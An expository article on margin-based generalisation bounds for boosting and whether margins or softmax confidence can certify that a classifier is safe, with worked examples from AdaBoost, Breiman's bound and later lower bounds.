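# Whether margin and confidence statistics can certify that a classifier is safe

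## Margins, confidence and the argument from them to safety

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. A handwriting reader assigns a scanned digit one of ten numerals, and a camera system in a car might label each frame "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Most classifiers give every candidate label a score or a number of votes and output the label with the highest total. That label's lead over the rest indicates how decisive the prediction was, and margins and confidence scores measure this lead. Learning theory connects large margins on training data with low error on new data, which suggests that such statistics might serve as evidence that a classifier is safe to use. Whether they can depends on what each statistic measures and how many further steps are needed to conclude from it that the classifier is safe.

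### Training error, true error and the gap between them

A learning algorithm builds a classifier from training data, which consists of example inputs paired with their correct labels. The training error is the share of those examples that the classifier gets wrong. Users care about the true error, the probability that the classifier mislabels a new example. Nobody can calculate it directly, because it depends on examples nobody has collected yet.

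One assumption connects the two. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998), a paper on why voting methods work, states it in its usual form: a fixed but unknown probability distribution generates every example independently of the others. If a developer collects ten thousand video frames from a single drive, the examples are far from independent, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same street. If the manufacturer later changes the camera, the distribution is no longer fixed.

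Even when the assumption holds, the training error tends to flatter the classifier, since the algorithm chose it to fit those very examples. The shortfall is the generalisation gap, which Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, write as

$$\mathrm{Gap}(w) = R(w) - \hat{R}(w).$$

Here $w$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $R$ for its average loss over the whole source and $\hat{R}$ for its average loss on the training set. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, $R$ is the true error and $\hat{R}$ is the training error. A classifier with a training error of 1% and a true error of 6% has a gap of five percentage points. Developers estimate the true error on test data, which are labelled examples from the same source that they kept out of training. The test error is the share of these examples that the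 classifier labels wrongly.

Training error alone can be a nearly useless guide to the gap between training and test accuracy. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) compares three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. All three had a training accuracy close to 100%, but their test accuracies were 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%, leaving gaps of about 45, 29 and 15 points. The network with the lowest test accuracy was trained on data with a fifth of the labels corrupted. A statistic that predicts the gap from training data therefore has to use more than the number of mistakes, and the obvious candidate is how decisively the classifier gets its correct answers.

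### The voting margin

A voting classifier takes the weighted majority vote of many simple base classifiers, often decision trees. Scale the weights so that they sum to one. The voting margin of an example is then the weight of the correct votes minus the weight of the wrong votes. For two labels, written +1 and −1, Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, put this in one formula:

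$$\mathrm{margin}(x,y) = \frac{y\sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)}{\sum_t \alpha_t}.$$

Here $h_t(x)$ is the vote of base classifier $t$ on input $x$, $\alpha_t$ is its weight, and $y$ is the correct label. The result lies between −1 and 1. Its sign shows whether the weighted vote was correct, and its absolute value shows how strongly the base classifiers agreed.

If five base classifiers have weights 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and the first three vote for the correct label, the correct votes weigh 0.75 and the wrong ones 0.25, so the margin is 0.5. The correct label would still lead by 0.45 to 0.25 without the heaviest classifier, and a tie among all five would require moving a quarter of the total weight from the correct side to the wrong side. If only the last three were correct, the margin would be 0.45 minus 0.55, or −0.1, which is a narrow mistake.

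With more than two labels, Schapire and colleagues subtract only the largest weight given to any single wrong label. If the two dissenters in the example choose different wrong labels, the margin rises to 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.6.

Each training example has its own margin, so researchers summarise the margins across the training set. The minimum margin is the smallest value. The margin distribution is all the values together, which researchers usually plot as a curve showing, for each threshold, the share of examples whose margin is no larger. This curve can keep changing after the training error has stopped changing. Schapire and colleagues trained a letter recogniser with AdaBoost, an algorithm that adds base classifiers (here trees) one at a time and concentrates on the examples that the vote so far handles worst. After five trees the training error was already zero, but 7.7% of the training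 examples still had a margin below 0.5. After 100 trees none did. The test error fell from 8.4% with five trees to 3.1% with a thousand.

### Distance from a linear boundary

"Margin" also has a geometric meaning. A linear classifier with two labels computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and predicts +1 or −1 according to its sign; the points with a score of zero form the boundary. The signed distance of an example from that boundary is

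$$\frac{y\,(w \cdot x + b)}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the ordinary length of the weight vector. It is positive when the example lies on the correct side. For the score $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$, the point (4, 2) has a score of 10, and the weight vector (3, 4) has a length of 5, so the point lies 2 units from the boundary. Multiply all three coefficients by five and the score becomes 50, the length 25, and the distance is still 2.

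The distance measures how far an input must move before its label changes, while a large voting margin means that small changes in the weights are unlikely to alter the outcome of the vote. The two are related because a vote is itself a linear classifier whose inputs are the base classifiers' votes. Schapire and colleagues point out that the voting margin divides by the sum of the weights, and the distance by the length of the weight vector. A reported margin therefore means little unless the divisor is also given. For the five base classifiers above, the sum is 1 and the length is about 0.47, so the same vote has a margin of 0.5 under the first convention and 1.05 under the second.

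In a deep network the boundary is curved and no such formula exists. Jiang and colleagues define the distance as the smallest change to the input that makes two labels' scores equal, and note that calculating it exactly is intractable. They approximate it by dividing the difference between the two scores by the length of that difference's gradient, which measures how fast the difference changes with the input. They also apply the formula at hidden layers, where the scale is again arbitrary. In a network of ReLU units (which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero), multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's weights by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies the distances at the first of those layers by that constant. They therefore divide each distance by a measure of how widely the layer's values spread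 over the training set.

### Output margin and confidence

The simplest measure of a neural network's decisiveness uses only its scores. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) defines the output margin as the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The margin is positive when the prediction is right. It has no fixed range, because the definition does not set the scale of the scores.

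Confidence is the probability that a classifier reports for the label it predicts. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the usual way of getting it from the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the softmax function:

$$\hat{p} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a network with two labels gives scores of 2 and 0. The confidence is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88. Multiplying both scores by five gives 10 and 0, and the confidence rises to 0.99995. The largest score stays the largest on every input, so the network's predictions and test error don't change. A developer could do this by multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by five. Guo and colleagues study this operation as temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a number $T$; multiplying by five corresponds to $T = 0.2$. They use it to bring confidence closer to accuracy,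 but it can move confidence in either direction. With $T = 5$, the confidence in this example falls to 0.60. Raw scores can therefore be made as large as anyone likes, and confidences as close to 1, without improving the classifier.

Another difference that matters for safety is that a developer can calculate the output margin only for labelled examples, because it depends on the correct label. Confidence refers to the predicted label, so it is available for every input in use. If the network above gives scores of 2 and 0 and the second label is correct, the output margin is −2 but the confidence is still 0.88. Confidence also depends on the number of labels. When one label has a score of 2 and nine others have a score of 0, the lead is again 2, but the confidence is only 0.45, because softmax divides by a sum over all the labels.

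| Statistic | Needs the correct label? | Range | Effect of multiplying all weights or scores by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting margin | Yes | −1 to 1 | None |
| Distance from a linear boundary | Only for its sign | Any number | None |
| Output margin | Yes | Any number | Five times as large |
| Confidence | No | 1/K to 1 with K labels | Moves towards 1, unless the top scores tie |

### What a certificate could claim

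A certificate is a claim that a third party can check. It includes the property claimed, the assumptions and the probability that the claim is wrong. In Tan and colleagues' scheme, one party computes the certificate and another verifies it. They call this auditing when the verifier may see the training data. Otherwise, the developer can supply a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that keeps the underlying data secret. They certify that a statistic of the model and its training set is below a public threshold. The statistic is a form of sharpness, which measures how much perturbing the parameters raises the training loss. In principle, a developer could use the same method to certify that 95% of the training examples have a voting margin above 0.5.

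Such a certificate would be true and checkable, but it would cover only the training set. Tan and colleagues state explicitly that their proof establishes the value of the statistic, not its link to the generalisation gap. To bear on safety, a certificate must cover inputs outside the training set, and it can do so by making one of three quite different claims.

A certificate may be a claim that the average error rate is low, for instance that the true error is at most 3% with probability at least 99% over the draw of the training set. This claim is about a source of data and doesn't indicate which inputs the classifier will get wrong. The average may also cover only some of the inputs. *ShiftGuard* (2026), for example, compares scores for choosing which images a classifier should accept, and a selection rule passes only if an upper bound on its errors meets a target.

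The certificate may instead promise that no change to one input, up to a stated size, will alter its predicted label. The lead of the top score bears directly on this promise. If the scores change by amounts that together form a vector of length $d$, the difference between any two of them changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$, so a lead larger than that cannot vanish. With scores of 2 and 0, for example, the smallest change that produces a tie moves both to 1. That change has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound equals the lead of 2. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that no image with a lead above this limit switched label in its experiments. It treats this result only as a check on its handling of the scores, because the bound guarantees it. The certificate would not show that the label is correct, since a wrong label can also be stable.

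People exposed to the system care about a third claim, that its use carries an acceptable risk of harm. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as the reduction of both risk and uncertainty for harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if the loss it causes exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected loss when the probabilities are known, and uncertainty covers the cases where they are not. The same error rate can therefore be trivial in one application and grave in another. Varshney contrasts a web portal that picks its top news story with medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. The number of predictions matters too. If a diagnostic classifier has a true error rate of 1% and its errors are independent, it has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake among 20 patients, and a single mistake means an observed error rate of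 5% for that group.

### The argument in five premises

An argument from margins or confidence to safety has to get from a calculation on training data to the claim about harm. Written out in full, it runs:

1. The classifier's margins or confidences on the training data are large.
2. Large values imply low error on new data from the same source.
3. The limit on the error obtained in this way is low enough for the requirement.
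4. The inputs met in use come from that source.
5. A low average error is what safety requires.

Together, these premises would imply that the classifier is safe to use. Each needs a different kind of evidence, and support for one does not make up for a lack of support for another.

If the statistic has a fixed scale, anyone with the model and the training data can check whether its values are large. Inferring performance on new data from those values is a matter for learning theory. Reyzin and Schapire summarise the idea for AdaBoost by saying that further rounds of training raise the margins, and that the greater confidence on the training examples carries over into better performance on test data. "Imply" can mean either that there is a proved upper limit on the true error that falls as the margins grow, which a margin bound provides, or that researchers have observed a correlation across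 many trained models. The third premise needs a limit, so a correlation alone is not enough. An argument from confidence also needs calibration, which is the agreement between reported confidence and the share of predictions that prove correct.

Whether the limit is low enough depends on the maximum error allowed, which is set outside learning theory. If the requirement is an error of at most 1% and the proved limit is 3%, the premise that the limit is low enough is false, even if the true error happens to be 0.5%. Regulators have begun to ask for such limits. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that a concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, requires quantifiable generalisation bounds.

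The fourth premise is about the conditions in which the classifier will run. The evidence for it has to come from knowing how the developer gathered the data and where the operator will use the system. Margins can't supply that evidence, because they are calculated under the independence assumption, which already assumes a single source. The last premise moves from how often errors occur to how much harm they do, so it depends on the matters Varshney lists: how much harm each kind of error does, how many predictions people will rely on, and what happens on rare inputs that barely affect an average.

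This chain does not include a guarantee that the label is stable. Such a guarantee needs no assumption about where an input came from, but using it to argue for safety requires showing separately that the original label was correct.

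## How a bound on error follows from margins

Schapire and colleagues proved a theorem linking large margins to low error in voting classifiers. They wanted to explain why AdaBoost's test error, in the letter recogniser described above, kept falling after the training error had reached zero, when the theory of the time predicted that it would rise. Their explanation is that a vote with large margins behaves almost like a vote among far fewer base classifiers, and that only a limited number of such small votes exist.

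### How AdaBoost builds a vote

The algorithm comes from Freund and Schapire (1997), *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*. With two labels, +1 and −1, it works as follows.

AdaBoost keeps a weight $D_t(i)$ for every training example $i$ in every round $t$. These example weights sum to one and start out equal, at $1/m$ for $m$ examples. In each round a base learning algorithm, such as a program that grows decision trees, looks for a base classifier $h_t$ with a low weighted error $\varepsilon_t$, which is the total weight of the examples that $h_t$ gets wrong. The edge of the base classifier is $\gamma_t = \tfrac12 - \varepsilon_t$, the amount by which it beats a coin toss on the weighted examples. AdaBoost then gives it a vote of

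$$\alpha_t = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}.$$

An edge of zero earns no vote, a weighted error of 0.3 earns 0.42, and one of 0.1 earns 1.10. Before the next round, AdaBoost updates the example weights:

$$D_{t+1}(i) = \frac{D_t(i)\,e^{-\alpha_t y_i h_t(x_i)}}{Z_t}.$$

This update multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by $e^{\alpha_t}$ and divides the weight of each correctly classified example by the same factor. The constant $Z_t$ rescales the weights so they sum to one again. After $T$ rounds, the final classifier predicts the sign of $F(x) = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)$.

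Schapire, in *A Boosting Tutorial*, runs three rounds on a toy data set and gets weighted errors of 0.30, 0.21 and 0.14, which give votes of 0.42, 0.65 and 0.92. These values fit a set of ten examples on which each base classifier gets a different three wrong. Each example starts with a weight of 0.1. After round one, the update raises the weights of the three misclassified examples to 1/6 each and lowers the other seven to 1/14 each. The misclassified examples now carry exactly half the total weight, so the first base classifier would do no better than chance on the reweighted examples. To do better, the next one has to correctly classify examples that the first got wrong.

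After the third round, the vote labels all ten examples correctly. Divided by the sum of the votes, the margin is 0.58 for the examples that only $h_1$ missed, 0.35 for those that only $h_2$ missed, 0.08 for those that only $h_3$ missed, and 1 for the remaining example, which all three classifiers labeled correctly. A fourth round would start with a weight of 0.167 on each of the three examples with the smallest margin and 0.026 on the example with margin 1. So even when the training error is zero, AdaBoost gives more weight in the next round to examples with smaller margins so far.

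Freund and Schapire, in *A Tutorial on Boosting*, prove how fast the training error must fall. Multiplying out all the updates shows that

$$\text{training error} \;\le\; \frac1m\sum_i e^{-y_iF(x_i)} \;=\; \prod_t Z_t \;=\; \prod_t\sqrt{1-4\gamma_t^2} \;\le\; e^{-2\sum_t\gamma_t^2}.$$

The inequality on the left holds because $y_iF(x_i)$ is zero or negative for every mistake, so each mistake adds at least 1 to the sum. If every edge is at least 0.1 and there are 16,000 training examples, the bound drops below 1/16,000 after 485 rounds, so the classifier then makes no mistakes on the training examples.

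Schapire and colleagues extend this argument from mistakes to small margins. The share of training examples with a margin of at most $\theta$ cannot exceed

$$\prod_t\sqrt{(1-2\gamma_t)^{1-\theta}(1+2\gamma_t)^{1+\theta}}.$$

If the edges never fall below some value larger than $\theta$, this product shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With edges of at least 0.1 and 16,000 examples, no example can have a margin of 0.05 or less after 943 rounds. In practice the edges tend to shrink as the hard examples gain weight, possibly to zero, and the paper does not establish when they shrink slowly enough for the bound to stay useful.

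The average of $e^{-y_iF(x_i)}$ measures how decisively the vote fits the training data, but it uses $F$ without dividing by the sum of the votes. A low average does not guarantee a low test error. *Explaining AdaBoost* (Schapire, 2013) reports an experiment with 1,000 training examples, each a random string of 10,000 plus and minus signs, in which the correct label was the majority of three fixed positions. Ordinary AdaBoost labelled the test data perfectly from the third round on. Gradient descent and a version of AdaBoost that picked its base classifiers at random made the average just as low, but their test errors never dropped much below 40%.

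### The early bound and the letter experiment

Everything proved so far concerns the training set. To get from there to new data, Freund and Schapire first used the general theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which limits the generalisation gap by the richness of the set of classifiers that the algorithm can choose from. The measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. For a vote it grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the resulting bound is

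$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{Td}{m}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the base classifiers. Going from 5 rounds to 1,000 multiplies the term under the $O$ by $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14. Once the training error has reached zero, further rounds can only make this limit worse. The bound therefore suggests that test error will fall at first and then climb. Schapire shows a run on a heart-disease data set that does just this, so the prediction is not always wrong. The trouble is that it applies to every run, and many runs look nothing like it.

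One of these is the run that produced the letter recogniser. The task is to identify capital letters from 20 fonts, each image randomly distorted and reduced to 16 numbers. Schapire and colleagues trained on 16,000 images and tested on 4,000, with C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees, as the base learning algorithm. A single C4.5 tree had a test error of 13.8%. Bagging, which grows each tree on a random resample of the training data and lets all trees vote equally, reached 6.6% with 1,000 trees. AdaBoost did better:

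| Trees in the vote | Training error | Test error | Training examples with a margin of at most 0.5 | Minimum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 8.4% | 7.7% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0% | 3.3% | 0% | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 3.1% | 0% | 0.55 |

The thousand-tree vote, which contained more than two million nodes, made about 124 mistakes on the 4,000 test images, while the five-tree vote made about 336. We would have expected the opposite from size and training error alone, because the five-tree vote was 200 times smaller and fitted the training data equally well.

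Most of the improvement came early, while the margins were rising fastest. Going from 100 trees to 1,000 prevented only about eight more mistakes, too few to mean much in a single run. Because the margins and the number of trees increased together, this run alone cannot show that larger margins reduced the error. Reyzin and Schapire also mention runs in which the test error slowly rose again after an extremely large number of rounds. The letter run does establish that the early bound omits something that matters, and the size of the margins was the only training statistic in the table that changed after round five.

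### The theorem

Let $f$ be a vote whose weights sum to one, so that $y f(x)$ is the voting margin of an example. Let $H$ be the set of possible base classifiers, fixed before anyone sees the data, and $|H|$ their number. The theorem of Schapire and colleagues is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every vote $f$ and every threshold $\theta > 0$ satisfy

$$P_D[\,yf(x)\le 0\,] \;\le\; P_S[\,yf(x)\le\theta\,] \;+\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln m\,\ln|H|}{m\,\theta^2}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

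The left side is the true error, with a tied vote counted as a mistake. On the right, $P_S[\,yf(x)\le\theta\,]$ is the share of training examples whose margin is at most $\theta$, and the rest is a complexity term that shrinks as the training set or the threshold grows. This term depends on the number of base classifiers only through its logarithm, which is roughly the length of the description needed to identify one of them. $\ln|H|$ is 13.8 for a million possible base classifiers and 27.6 for a trillion.

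The bound does not depend on the number of rounds. With $\theta$ = 0.5 on the letter data, the complexity term is the same for 5 trees as for 1,000, while the share of small margins falls from 7.7% to zero. Because the theorem covers all thresholds at once, a user may also choose $\theta$ after looking at the margins. If $\theta$ is set just under the minimum margin, the share of small margins is zero in both cases, but $\theta$ rises from about 0.14 to 0.55, which makes the complexity term almost four times smaller. With either choice of $\theta$, the bound tightens as AdaBoost adds trees, and the test error also falls.

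### Why it holds

Let $f$ be any vote, no matter how many base classifiers it combines. $N$ base classifiers are drawn from it independently and with replacement, each with probability equal to its weight in $f$, and $g$ is the unweighted average of their votes. For example, if $f$ gives three trees the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, ten draws will contain on average five copies of the first tree, three of the second and two of the third. If the draws match those numbers exactly, $g$ equals $f$. On every input $x$, the expected value of $g(x)$ is $f(x)$.

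If $f$ has a large margin on an example, $g$ usually does too after this sampling. Suppose $f$ has a margin above $\theta$ on some example. For $g$ to have a margin of $\theta/2$ or less there, the average of $N$ independent draws, each +1 or −1, must fall below its expected value by more than $\theta/2$. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far such averages fall from their expected values, puts the probability of this at no more than $e^{-N\theta^2/8}$. The same bound applies to the probability that $g$ has a margin above $\theta/2$ on an example that $f$ mislabels. With $\theta = 0.5$ and 200 draws, the bound is 0.2%. With $\theta = 0.1$, the same bound requires 5,000 draws.

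Applied to new examples and to the training set, this gives

$$P_D[\,yf\le 0\,] \le P_D[\,yg\le\tfrac\theta2\,] + e^{-N\theta^2/8},$$

$$P_S[\,yg\le\tfrac\theta2\,] \le P_S[\,yf\le\theta\,] + e^{-N\theta^2/8},$$

where the probabilities for $g$ also take in the random draw of $g$. To join the two lines, the proof needs a limit on how far $P_D[\,yg\le\theta/2\,]$ can exceed its counterpart on the training set. This would be hard to get for $f$ directly, since there are infinitely many ways to weight a vote. For $g$ it is a matter of counting.

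Each of the $N$ draws has $|H|$ possible outcomes, so at most $|H|^N$ small votes exist. The margin of a small vote can take only $N+1$ different values, so $N+1$ thresholds cover every case. For one particular small vote and one threshold, fixed in advance, the Chernoff bound applies again, this time to the $m$ independent training examples. The probability that the training share lies more than $\eta$ below the true probability is at most $e^{-2m\eta^2}$. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. The chance that the training set misleads by more than $\eta$ about any of the small votes is therefore at most

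$$(N+1)\,|H|^N\,e^{-2m\eta^2}.$$

Setting this equal to the permitted probability of failure and solving for $\eta$ gives a value close to $\sqrt{N\ln|H|/(2m)}$. The resulting bound holds for all small votes at once, so it also holds on average over the small votes drawn from any $f$, and counting finitely many small votes is enough to cover the infinitely many weightings.

Put together, the steps give

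$$P_D[\,yf\le0\,] \;\le\; P_S[\,yf\le\theta\,] + 2e^{-N\theta^2/8} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{N(N+1)^2|H|^N}{\delta}}.$$

The additional factor $N(N+1)$ inside the logarithm comes from a further union bound, over all values of $N$. It pays for the freedom to choose $N$ after the fact. A larger $N$ makes the sampling more faithful but increases the number of small votes to be counted. Schapire and colleagues settle on $N = (4/\theta^2)\ln(m/\ln|H|)$, rounded up to a whole number. With this choice the exponential is no larger than $\sqrt{\ln|H|/m}$, and the main part of the square root becomes

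$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\ln|H|}{m\,\theta^2}\,\ln\frac{m}{\ln|H|}}.$$

Each factor in the theorem comes from a step in the argument. The $1/m$ reflects how accurately $m$ independent examples estimate a probability. Each draw contributes a $\ln|H|$ because the bound must hold whichever base classifier is drawn. The $1/\theta^2$ appears because preserving a smaller margin takes more draws. The $\ln m$ comes from making sampling failures as rare as the rest of the bound requires.

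The bound does not depend on the number of rounds because the union bound counts small votes, whose size $N$ depends only on $\theta$, $m$ and $|H|$. With 16,000 examples, a million possible base classifiers and a threshold of 0.5, $N$ is 113, whether the original vote has five members or a million. The proof does not use AdaBoost either. The theorem applies to any weighted vote over $H$, including one produced by bagging, and the rounds of AdaBoost matter only in so far as they raise the margins. Schapire and colleagues describe this as a roundabout return to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, since the vote can be complex as long as it stays close to something simple.

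With $k$ labels instead of two (the letter data has 26), the small vote must keep the correct label ahead of every rival, and each rival adds a chance of failure. This changes $\ln m$ to $\ln(mk^2)$. If the set of base classifiers is infinite, as with trees that may split a continuous measurement at any point, $\ln|H|$ is infinite too. A second version of the theorem therefore replaces $\ln m\,\ln|H|$ with $d\ln^2(m/d)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the base classifiers.

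### Ranking limits is not ranking errors

The theorem gives an upper bound on the true error but no lower bound. Suppose the upper bound is 20% for classifier A, which has the larger margins, and 30% for classifier B. Their true errors could still be 6% for A and 4% for B, in which case someone who picked A for its margins would have picked the classifier with the higher error. Schapire and colleagues accordingly claim only that better margins on the training set guarantee an improvement in the upper bound, not in the error itself.

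Larger margins guarantee a smaller bound on error only when everything else in the formula is equal. Apart from other logarithmic factors, the complexity term is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln|H|}/\theta$, so if $\ln|H|$ is four times as large, margins have to be twice as large to compensate. This matters when the two votes use different kinds of base classifier. Schapire and colleagues also boosted decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, on three data sets, and the margins stayed low. They presume that this did not raise the true error, because stumps are much simpler than full trees. Full trees also vary in size, depending on how a method reweights or resamples the data, so Schapire and colleagues warn that margin curves need not predict which of two voting methods will have the lower error.

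Small margins can still be a useful warning. In one construction from the paper, every training example gets its own base classifier, which outputs the correct label at that single point and the opposite label everywhere else. Each example also gets a second base classifier that outputs the example's label on every input. With $m$ training examples, that makes $2m$ equal votes. On each training example the correct votes outnumber the wrong ones by two, so the training error is zero and every margin is $1/m$. On any other input the votes tie. The vote has only memorised the training set, and the small margins are a sign of this even though the training error is zero. In the theorem, a threshold below $1/m$ makes the complexity term far greater than 100%, while any higher threshold counts every training example as a small margin, so the bound is vacuous.

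A classifier with a vacuous bound may still have a low error. Schapire and colleagues report that boosting often succeeds where their theory provides no guarantee. Reyzin and Schapire recount that an algorithm called arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost but did worse on test data in almost every case. This is consistent with the bound, which only limits how high the error can be.

Experiments have to show whether margins track test error in practice, and Schapire and colleagues made their claim about this more cautious between the two versions of their paper. In the 1997 conference version, they call a drop in the share of small margins "a good predictor" of improvements in test error. In the 1998 journal version, they replace that phrase with "a good correlation". They also doubt that a perfect theory is possible, meaning one that predicts the error accurately for every base learning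 algorithm and every source of independent examples. Real data and real algorithms have structure that such general assumptions leave out.

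## How loose margin bounds are

A margin bound helps certify a classifier only if its limit on the error is low enough for the requirement. Such a bound can be loose in two senses. A better proof might give a smaller limit from the same quantities, which are the margins, the number of examples and the size of the set of base classifiers. Or even the smallest limit provable from those quantities might be far above the error of most classifiers that share them. For voting classifiers, 27 years of work have almost eliminated the first kind of looseness, but the second remains, and no better proof can remove it.

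### The 1998 bound in numbers

Take a set of 4,000 decision stumps, for example 20 thresholds on each of 100 measurements, with either side of the threshold predicting +1. Suppose AdaBoost combines some of them into a vote on 10,000 training examples and every example ends up with a margin above 0.2. With $\theta$ = 0.2 the share of small margins is zero, so only the complexity term of the 1998 theorem is left. If the constant hidden in the $O$ is one, and ignoring the tiny part that depends on $\delta$, this term is

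$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m\,\ln|H|}{m\,\theta^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{9.21\times 8.29}{10{,}000\times 0.04}} \approx 0.44.$$

The vote classifies every training example correctly by a fair margin, yet the theorem only limits its true error to 44%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Reducing the term to 0.001 would take about 4.6 billion examples. Because of the square root, making the term ten times smaller takes more than a hundred times as much data.

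The bound is even looser with the true constants, which come from the proof in the previous section. For a 1% probability of failure, the best choice of $N$, the size of the small votes, is about 650 here. The sampling error then contributes 0.08 and the counting of small votes 0.52, so the limit is 0.60. Lowering the limit to 0.001 requires about 9.8 billion examples.

Stumps are a favourable case because there are so few of them. The thousand-tree letter recogniser had more than two million nodes, or over 2,000 per tree. Even if one bit per node could specify a tree, $\ln|H|$ would be about 1,390. At $\theta$ = 0.55, the minimum margin of that run, the complexity term would be about 1.7 with the constant set to one. The resulting limit on the error rate, 170%, is vacuous, while the measured test error was 3.1%.

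### Breiman's faster rate

Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, proved a bound that he described as sharper than those available at the time. It uses only the minimum margin, so $\theta$ is now the smallest margin in the training set. Leaving out constants and the part that depends on $\delta$, the limit is

$$\frac{\ln m\,\ln|H|}{m\,\theta^2},$$

which is the 1998 term without its square root. In the worked example it comes to 0.19, and an error of 0.001 takes about 3.1 million examples instead of 4.6 billion.

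The square root disappears because ruling out an event that never occurred in the sample is easier than estimating how often a fairly common one occurs. Suppose a small vote has a low margin on 1% of all inputs. The probability that 1,000 independent training examples include none of these inputs is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. The Chernoff bound in the 1998 proof, which holds for any true probability, limits the probability of a shortfall of one percentage point in 1,000 examples only to $e^{-0.2}$, or about 0.82. When every training margin exceeds $\theta$, the first kind of calculation applies, and the union bound over small votes then gives a limit proportional to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$.

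This faster rate comes with large constants. Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, state Breiman's theorem in full. With $R = 32\ln(2|H|)/(m\theta^2)$, and provided that $\theta$ exceeds $4\sqrt{2/|H|}$ and $R$ is at most $2m$, the true error is with probability at least $1-\delta$ no more than

$$R\left(\ln(2m)+\ln\frac1R+1\right)+\frac1m\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}.$$

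The worked example meets both conditions. With 10,000 examples, $R$ is 0.72, the bracket is 11.2, and the limit on the error is 8.1, or 810%, much higher than the older theorem's limit. The "sharper" theorem's limit falls below 100% only at about 116,000 examples and reaches 0.1% at about 225 million. It becomes lower than the older limit only between four and five million examples, when both are near 4%. A "sharper" limit falls faster as data accumulate, but it isn't necessarily lower for a developer's fixed data set.

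Breiman's bound also depends on a single example, because it uses the minimum margin, which is sensitive to outliers, as noted in later work on lower bounds. If one training label is wrong and the vote rightly disagrees with it, the minimum margin is negative and the theorem no longer applies. Gao and Zhou removed this weakness with a bound that allows some small margins and reduces to Breiman's rate when there are none. Their bound has the form $s + O(\sqrt{sA} + A)$, where $s$ is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\theta$ and $A$ is $\ln m\,\ln|H|/(m\theta^2)$. With their constants, one version of the bound comes to 3.9 in the worked example, which is again vacuous.

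### What a lower bound rules out

By this point it was unclear whether the remaining slack came from the proofs or from the margins themselves. A lower bound can settle this by giving a data distribution on which a vote with the stated margins has a large error, since no valid upper bound can be lower than that error. Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019) proved the first lower bounds for margins in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*.

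One of their two theorems applies to a wide range of sample sizes, to thresholds below 1/40 and to any permitted share $\tau$ of small margins up to 49%. For each such choice there is a source of data and a finite set $H$ with the following property. With probability at least 1/100 over the training sample, some vote over $H$ has at most a share $\tau$ of its training margins below $\theta$, and yet its true error is at least

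$$\tau + \Omega\!\left(\frac{\ln|H|\,\ln m}{m\,\theta^2}+\sqrt{\tau\,\frac{\ln|H|}{m\,\theta^2}}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least some fixed positive multiple of". For $\tau$ = 0 this is Breiman's rate.

The construction behind this result is simple when $\tau$ is zero. There are roughly $m/\ln m$ equally likely inputs, all with the correct label +1. A random sample of $m$ examples misses some of them. With a million training examples and 145,000 inputs, each input appears about seven times on average, but about 147 never appear. A vote that outputs +1 on every input in the sample and −1 on the missing ones has zero training error but is wrong on every missing input.

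The difficult part of the proof is building such a vote from a small set of base classifiers while keeping a margin of $\theta$ on every training example, which would be easy with an enormous set. Grønlund and colleagues show that a randomly generated set lets the vote be wrong on about $\ln|H|/\theta^2$ unseen inputs. Each of these inputs has a probability of about $\ln m/m$, and multiplying this probability by the number of inputs gives the error in the theorem.

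For the same source, the set $H$ can include a base classifier that answers +1 on every input, and a vote that gives it all the weight never errs. Neither this vote nor the bad one has any small margins at the threshold $\theta$. They also have the same $m$, $|H|$ and $\delta$, so a formula that uses only these quantities must give both the same limit, which must be high enough to cover the bad vote's error.

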